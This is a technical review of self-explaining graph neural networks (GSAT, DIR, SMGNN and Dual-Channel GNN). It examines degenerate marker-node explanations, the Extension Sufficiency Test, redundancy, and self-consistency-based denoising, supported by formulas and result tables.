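GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention) limits the information that reaches the classifier by adding randomness. During training it keeps part $i$ of the graph with probability $p_i$, and it pays a penalty when this probability differs from a preset value $r$:

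$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_i \Big(p_i \log\frac{p_i}{r} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-r}\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. With $r = 0.5$, a part with a score of 0.5 costs nothing, but it is missing from half of the samples, so the classifier can't rely on it. Keeping a part for certain costs $\log(1/r)$, or 0.69. With $r = 0.7$, keeping a part for certain costs 0.36 and dropping it for certain costs 1.20. An irrelevant part therefore ends up with a score of $r$, not 0, and the weighted graph can stay quite full. In the experiments by Tai and colleagues, the average edge score of GSAT on BA-2Motifs was 0.74.

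DIR (Discovering Invariant Rationales) is a causal method. Such methods try to separate the causes of a label from features that merely accompany it. DIR keeps a fixed share $K$ of each graph as its explanation. With $K = 50\%$, a graph of 40 nodes always gets an explanation of 20 nodes, whether its label depends on 5 nodes or 30.

SMGNN comes from Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. It penalises the average score directly. For a graph with $n$ parts, its loss is

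$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_i p_i + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i\big(-p_i\log p_i - (1-p_i)\log(1-p_i)\big)$$

The last term pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, as in GNNExplainer. (The published formula gives this term the opposite sign, which would reward undecided scores of 0.5 and is probably a misprint.)

### Faithful by construction, and the first doubts

The argument for these models is that the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, so whatever it used must be in that subgraph. B-cos GNNs are also meant to be faithful by construction, but their faithfulness rests on an exact sum of contributions. Not every model in this family restricts its classifier to the subgraph. Tai and colleagues point out that CAL, a causal method, uses the full graph for its final prediction.

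Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, were among the first to test whether these networks' explanations are faithful. They tested GISST, a forerunner of SMGNN, as well as ProtGNN and PIGNN, which compare the input with learned examples called prototypes. As a control, they compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. The table shows some of the results, including those for two versions of PIGNN. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain.

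| Model and dataset | Fid- (lower is better) | Fid-, random | Fid+ (higher is better) | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST, BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| PIGNN+P, BBBP | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN+T, BA-2Motifs | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The same model could be clearly better than random subgraphs on one dataset and worse on another. On MUTAG, ProtGNN got a perfect score on one measure of sufficiency, but so did random subgraphs. Some gaps are within the variation between runs, which was 0.25 for GISST's Fid- on BBBP.

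Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype models are faithful to their prototypes, but that this faithfulness is lost when a prototype is translated into a subgraph. GISST has no prototypes, so its results need another explanation. Soft selection may be the reason, since the test keeps only the highest-scored edges, while the classifier also received the others in weakened form. Christiansen and colleagues call the explanations necessary rather than sufficient, but by their own definitions the models did better on sufficiency. They did not test GSAT or DIR.

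### Minimal and prime-implicant explanations

Azzolin and colleagues asked what these networks would select if training worked perfectly. They assumed that the network always predicts correctly, that the extractor is hard (it either keeps or drops each part of the graph), and that the classifier applies the true rule to any subgraph it receives. Under these assumptions, the penalties of GSAT and GISST are lowest when the extractor returns the smallest subgraph with the same label as the full graph. They call this a trivial explanation, though "minimal" is a more descriptive name.

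A prime-implicant explanation, a concept from logic, must meet a stricter condition. The label must stay the same no matter how much of the original graph we add back to the explanation, and no smaller part of the explanation may have this property.

To see the difference, suppose one network checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle.

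| Rule | Minimal | Prime implicant | Smallest that is sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one edge | One edge | One edge | All three edges |
| No isolated node | One edge | Two edges | Two edges |

A single edge with its two end nodes gets a yes under the rule about isolated nodes, so it is a minimal explanation. But adding the third node without its edges changes the answer to no, so one edge doesn't guarantee the prediction. Two edges do guarantee it, because they reach all three nodes. The two networks have identical minimal explanations on every graph where they agree, so a user could never use these explanations to distinguish the networks.

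Minimal explanations of negative predictions are even less informative. For example, the second network gives a negative prediction for a graph of three nodes of which only two are connected. Any single node taken alone is isolated and also gets a negative prediction, so all three nodes are equally good minimal explanations, although a user would expect the isolated node as the reason.

Minimal explanations do work for one important family of rules, those that label a graph positive because it contains some pattern, such as a certain chemical group. Adding more of the graph to the explanation can't remove the pattern. Azzolin and colleagues prove that every minimal explanation of such a prediction is also a prime implicant. Most benchmarks with planted shapes use such rules, which may be one reason self-explaining GNNs look good on them.

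Even then, the explanation can fail a test of necessity. If the rule is "at least one edge", deleting one edge of the triangle leaves two others, so the prediction doesn't change. Azzolin and colleagues score faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so this explanation scores zero.

Training networks to produce prime implicants instead is not practical. Checking one requires the network's output on every subgraph that contains it, and prime implicants can be very large. For the rule about isolated nodes, a prime implicant has to include every node of the graph.

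### A second channel for simple rules

Azzolin and colleagues instead take some of the work away from the subgraph. Their Dual-Channel GNN runs a self-explaining GNN next to a simple model that people can read directly. In the experiments, this second model adds up the features of all nodes and applies one linear layer:

$$g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W\sum_{u} x_u\Big)$$

If the features are colours, the sum counts the nodes of each colour, and the weights in $W$ show how the model compares the counts. A small network combines the two channels and learns which to use.

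The design was tested on three tasks. In RedBlueNodes, which depends on counts, the model predicts which of two colours is more frequent. In GOODMotif, which depends on a shape, it predicts which shape a graph contains. In TopoFeature, which needs both, it predicts whether a graph contains a ring and at least two red nodes. The table shows accuracy in percent with SMGNN as the subgraph channel.

| Task | SMGNN alone | Dual-Channel | Without subgraph channel | Without rule channel |
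|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | 95 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| GOODMotif | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The network used the correct channel each time. On TopoFeature, its accuracy on graphs unlike those in training also rose, from 55% to 93% in one test and from 75% to 98% in another. On GOODMotif, accuracy rose from 65% to 82% in one such test but fell from 62% to 43% in another. Gains on real data were at most about two points, and on BBBP the Dual-Channel versions were a point worse. The synthetic tasks suit the design unusually well because solving them requires a linear rule on counts.

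### A green node that stands for a red majority

The analysis of minimal explanations assumed that the classifier applies the true rule to whatever it receives, but training does not enforce this. Because the extractor and the classifier are trained together, they can learn a code in which an irrelevant node stands for a label.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, a later paper from the same group, shows this with a counting task called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the network has to decide whether there are more blue ones. Each graph also contains exactly one green and one violet node, which have no edges and no bearing on the label. The following network is always right:

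- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It returns the green node if there are at least as many red as blue, and the violet node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "no" when it receives the green node and "yes" when it receives the violet one.

Given a graph with four red nodes, three blue nodes and one green node, the network outputs "no" and selects the green node as its explanation. But every graph has a green node, so its presence can't distinguish "yes" from "no". The extractor counted the red and blue nodes, and the explanation doesn't show this. The paper calls such explanations degenerate.

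The ordinary removal tests have trouble with this network:

| Test | Nodes left | Extractor returns | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 red, 3 blue, green, violet | Green | No |
| Keep only the explanation | Green | Green | No |
| Delete edges | 4 red, 3 blue, green, violet | Green | No |
| Remove the explanation | 4 red, 3 blue, violet | Nothing | Undecided |
| Keep the explanation and part of the rest | 2 red, 3 blue, green, violet | Violet | Yes |

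With only the green node left, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the answer stays "no" and Fid- is a perfect 0. Removing the green node leaves the classifier with no input and its probability drops to 0.5, so the explanation looks necessary too. Deleting edges changes nothing, because the task doesn't depend on them. Only adding back part of the graph exposes the code. (A violet explanation would not survive on its own, since a graph without blue nodes has no blue majority.)

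A prime-implicant explanation of the same prediction would be any three red nodes, because three blue nodes can't outnumber them. A user could learn something about the rule from it.

The green node faithfully explains only the classifier, since it was the classifier's only input. The user wants an explanation of the whole network, including the extractor.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The code is more than a curiosity, because the usual losses have no objection to it. The paper proves that a network of this kind reaches the lowest possible expected loss for SMGNN, GSAT, CAL and two relatives of GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin. The assumptions are:

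- a fixed rule determines the label of each graph;
- every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each class;
- the extractor is hard, so each score is either 1 or the value for irrelevant parts (0 in SMGNN and CAL, $r$ in the others);
- the explanation contains at least one node.

In the proof, the classification loss is zero because the code always gives the right answer. The size penalty is also as low as possible, because the explanation is a single node and no permitted explanation is smaller. In the nine-node graph above, the SMGNN penalty is $\lambda_1/9$ for the green node and $3\lambda_1/9$ for three red ones. The GSAT penalty with $r = 0.5$ is $0.69\lambda$ and $2.08\lambda$, respectively. Both losses are therefore lower for the degenerate explanation than for the informative one.

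CAL's safeguard against leaving evidence out of the explanation can fail. CAL gives the part of the graph outside the explanation to a separate classifier and trains that classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes. The classifier can do this by ignoring its input, even if the rest of the graph contains all the evidence.

Few real datasets have a marker node for each class in every graph, so the paper also proves a broader version that requires only that each graph contain at least one small subgraph from a set reserved for its label. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true evidence, using them as a code is penalized no more than showing the evidence.

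The theorem shows that degenerate solutions exist and are optimal, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't cover DIR, which has no size penalty. A Dual-Channel GNN could avoid the code on the counting task because its rule channel can compare the colours, but its subgraph channel trains with the same kind of loss.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

If one set of changes to the graph can miss a degenerate explanation, a test should allow more kinds of changes. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the explanation $R$, adds back any part of the rest, and records the largest change in the output:

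$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. A score of zero means that no such addition changes the prediction, which is also the main condition for a prime implicant. Trying all subgraphs would take too long, so in practice the test samples a limited number.

To compare EST with other metrics, the researchers needed explanations they knew were unfaithful, so they trained some models to return designated, irrelevant explanations, such as background pixels in images of digits or punctuation marks in film reviews. Most of these models classified about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers then gave each metric 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency metric rejected the explanation if any altered graph changed the predicted class, and a necessity metric rejected it if any left the class the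 same.

The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each metric rejected, given as a range across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. Higher is better. MNISTsp contains the digits and SST2P contains the reviews, both converted to graphs. A dash means that the explanations had no edges to remove.

| Metric | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
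| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid- | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Robust Fid+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Suf (swaps the rest for part of another graph) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Nec (removes a fixed number of edges) | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Counterfactual Fidelity (changes scores everywhere) | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST is the only metric whose rejection rate didn't collapse on any of the datasets. It rejected all of the explanations on MNISTsp and about half on RBGV and SST2P, where several other metrics rejected almost none. On MUTAG, Suf rejected slightly more than EST.

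About half of the degenerate explanations on RBGV passed EST. One likely reason is that a graph with a large red majority keeps that majority in most random subgraphs, so 50 attempts may not find a counterexample. With more attempts, the share that EST rejected rose to about 65%, while the share that the other metrics rejected either did not rise or levelled off at around 17%. Passing EST is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

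Failing EST doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, since distribution shift alone can change the prediction. The paper accepts this risk on the grounds that rejecting a faithful explanation is less harmful than accepting an unfaithful one. That seems reasonable for an audit, but it makes EST less suitable for ranking explainers. A benchmark of unfaithful explanations also favours strict metrics, since a metric that rejected everything would score 100. The paper partly addresses this with a separate check, in which EST accepted explanations that contained all the relevant information, while Suf and Counterfactual Fidelity wrongly rejected them.

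### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

The researchers then trained the same three designs with their usual losses and no designated explanation. They excluded DIR from two datasets because it had classified poorly.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | 59% | – |
| RBGV | DIR | 98% | 70% | Green and violet nodes |
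| RBGV | SMGNN | 99% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 95% | 2% | The digit |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | Background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 81% | 65% | Single atoms |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 78% | 75% | Single atoms |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84% | 0% | The whole graph |
| SST2P | DIR | 83% | 50% | Punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83% | 4% | Emotional words |

SMGNN produced sensible explanations of film reviews but degenerate ones of digits, so the design alone doesn't determine their quality. On RBGV, Fid- rejected only 12% of GSAT's explanations, compared with 54% of SMGNN's, though SMGNN's rate had a standard deviation of 45 points between training runs.

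The settings were not entirely ordinary, because the researchers chose them to favour small explanations. They cut DIR's share $K$ from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on SST2P. Accuracy fell by only about two points, which would be surprising if the selected nodes carried the evidence. Degenerate explanations may be rarer with the original, larger shares, but a user who wants a very short explanation is likely to choose settings like the smaller ones.

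GSAT's result on SST2P shows that EST can detect when an explanation is missing evidence, but not when it includes superfluous parts. If the explanation is the whole graph, there is nothing left to add back, so EST is always zero, which is a perfect score.

Earlier research on language models found the same codes and proposed a remedy. An extra network tries to predict the label from everything outside the explanation, and the extractor learns to prevent this. On the counting task, the extra network would succeed easily if the explanation left out the red and blue nodes, so the extractor would have to include them. However, this pushes every feature that correlates with the label into the explanation, whether or not the model uses it. The researchers also doubt that the remedy is enough, because DIR has a similar mechanism and still produced degenerate explanations.

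### Redundancy when the penalty is too weak

Explanations can also be too large. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied why two copies of the same self-explaining GNN, trained with different random seeds, select different edges. They trace the disagreement to weak limits on explanation size. If the limit allows 20 edges and the prediction needs 6, the other 14 are largely arbitrary, and each copy chooses different ones.

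Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy makes this worse, since extra edges rarely reduce accuracy. Graphs also differ in how much evidence they contain, so no single penalty suits all of them. The researchers found redundancy hard to eliminate, but they could reduce its effects by combining the explanations of several networks, which gives less weight to edges that only one network selects. Using five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one.

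A strong penalty on the size of the selected subgraph encourages the network to encode its prediction in the choice of subgraph, while a weak penalty encourages it to include irrelevant nodes and edges. Accuracy can stay high in both cases, so it is a poor guide for setting the penalty.

### Feeding the explanation back into the network

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, used a check that takes less computation and needs only one network. An explanation is self-consistent if the network selects the same parts again when given that explanation as a new input. Existing models' explanations often failed this check, and the changes occurred mostly on edges that the annotations label as unimportant.

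Their remedy is a short round of further training. It freezes the GNN that computes the node vectors and adjusts the extractor and the classifier, with an added loss for the difference between the two explanations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = \big|G_s^{(1)} - G_s^{(2)}\big|$$

where $G_s^{(1)}$ is the explanation of the full graph and $G_s^{(2)}$ the explanation of $G_s^{(1)}$.

Tai and colleagues write that a faithful explanation, in the sense that $f(G_s) = f(G)$, must be self-consistent. For a hard selection, the implication runs the other way. If $e(G_s) = G_s$, then

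$$f(G_s) = c(e(G_s)) = c(G_s) = f(G)$$

so self-consistency guarantees sufficiency. But an explanation can preserve the prediction without being self-consistent, because two different subgraphs can lead to the same class.

Self-consistency doesn't rule out degenerate explanations. Given the green node alone, the extractor in the counting example returns it again, so the explanation is self-consistent. The extractor wouldn't do the same for a lone violet node, but training with the added loss could make it do so. The code would then be stable for both classes but no more informative.

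An extractor that keeps everything is also self-consistent. Tai and colleagues' extractor came to keep nearly everything when they trained a GAT further on the mutagenicity molecules with no size penalty. Fid- fell from 0.37% to a perfect 0, but the average edge score rose from 0.89 to almost exactly 1, and agreement with the annotated edges fell from an AUC of 91.7 to 81.8. With a size penalty, the AUC was 98.3.

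### Why the second explanation differs

The 2026 study of self-inconsistency examines why the scores change. An edge's score depends on the vectors of its two end nodes, which depend on messages from the neighbourhood. By the second pass, the network has weakened some of those messages, so an edge that scored 0.9 partly because of its surroundings may drop to 0.5 even though the edge itself has not changed.

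To explain why important edges stay stable, Tai and colleagues propose that the network learns a fixed signal, positive or negative, for some edges and lets the scores of the others depend on their surroundings. They tested this on BA-2Motifs by measuring whether an edge's score changed more when the scores of neighbouring edges did. With a weak size penalty, this link was stronger for unimportant edges than for important ones. As they strengthened the penalty, the link also grew for important edges, and accuracy eventually fell from around 95% to 81%. They describe their account as a useful perspective, not a proof of the cause.

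Their method, Self-Denoising, uses the changes to correct the explanation. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.5 gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while one that stays at 0.8 keeps its 0.8 and moves ahead.

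With GIN as the underlying network, the correction improved agreement with the annotations in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 points, and required 4% to 6% more computation. It also added to the gains from combining several networks. Fid- results were mixed, improving from 2.1% to 1.1% for SMGNN on molecules with benzene rings but worsening from 0.4% to 1.2% for GAT on the mutagenicity molecules.

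The original prediction came from the uncorrected weights, so the corrected explanation no longer describes exactly what the classifier received. The scores don't reflect this mismatch. Running the classifier on the corrected weights removes it but can change the prediction.

### Agreement with annotations or fidelity

Tai and colleagues rely mainly on agreement with human annotations and give Fid- less weight. They argue that Fid- suffers from distribution shift and gives better scores to padded explanations. The GAT that kept every edge supports the second point. They also cite their own 2025 study as confirming that the annotations on their four datasets match what self-explaining GNNs use.

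In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, some models learned to return explanations very close to the human annotations while also relying on attributes that the explanations left out. These explanations would have scored highly on agreement with the annotations despite the omissions.

The result shows that a high AUC can't establish faithfulness by itself. It doesn't show that Self-Denoising produces misleading explanations, because these models had a designated target, unlike those of Tai and colleagues. The evidence a network uses can also change with its training settings. GSAT's explanations matched the annotations on the mutagenicity molecules almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.0. On MUTAG, a smaller set of similar molecules, GSAT with settings that favour small explanations marked single atoms that carried little information about the class.

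If the network uses the annotated edges, a gain in AUC after denoising is thus good evidence that the explanation contains less clutter. EST can help check whether the network uses those edges, because it tests for evidence outside the explanation, which neither AUC nor self-consistency would reveal. Testers could also edit the annotated group, as with planted shapes, and see whether both the selected subgraph and the prediction change.
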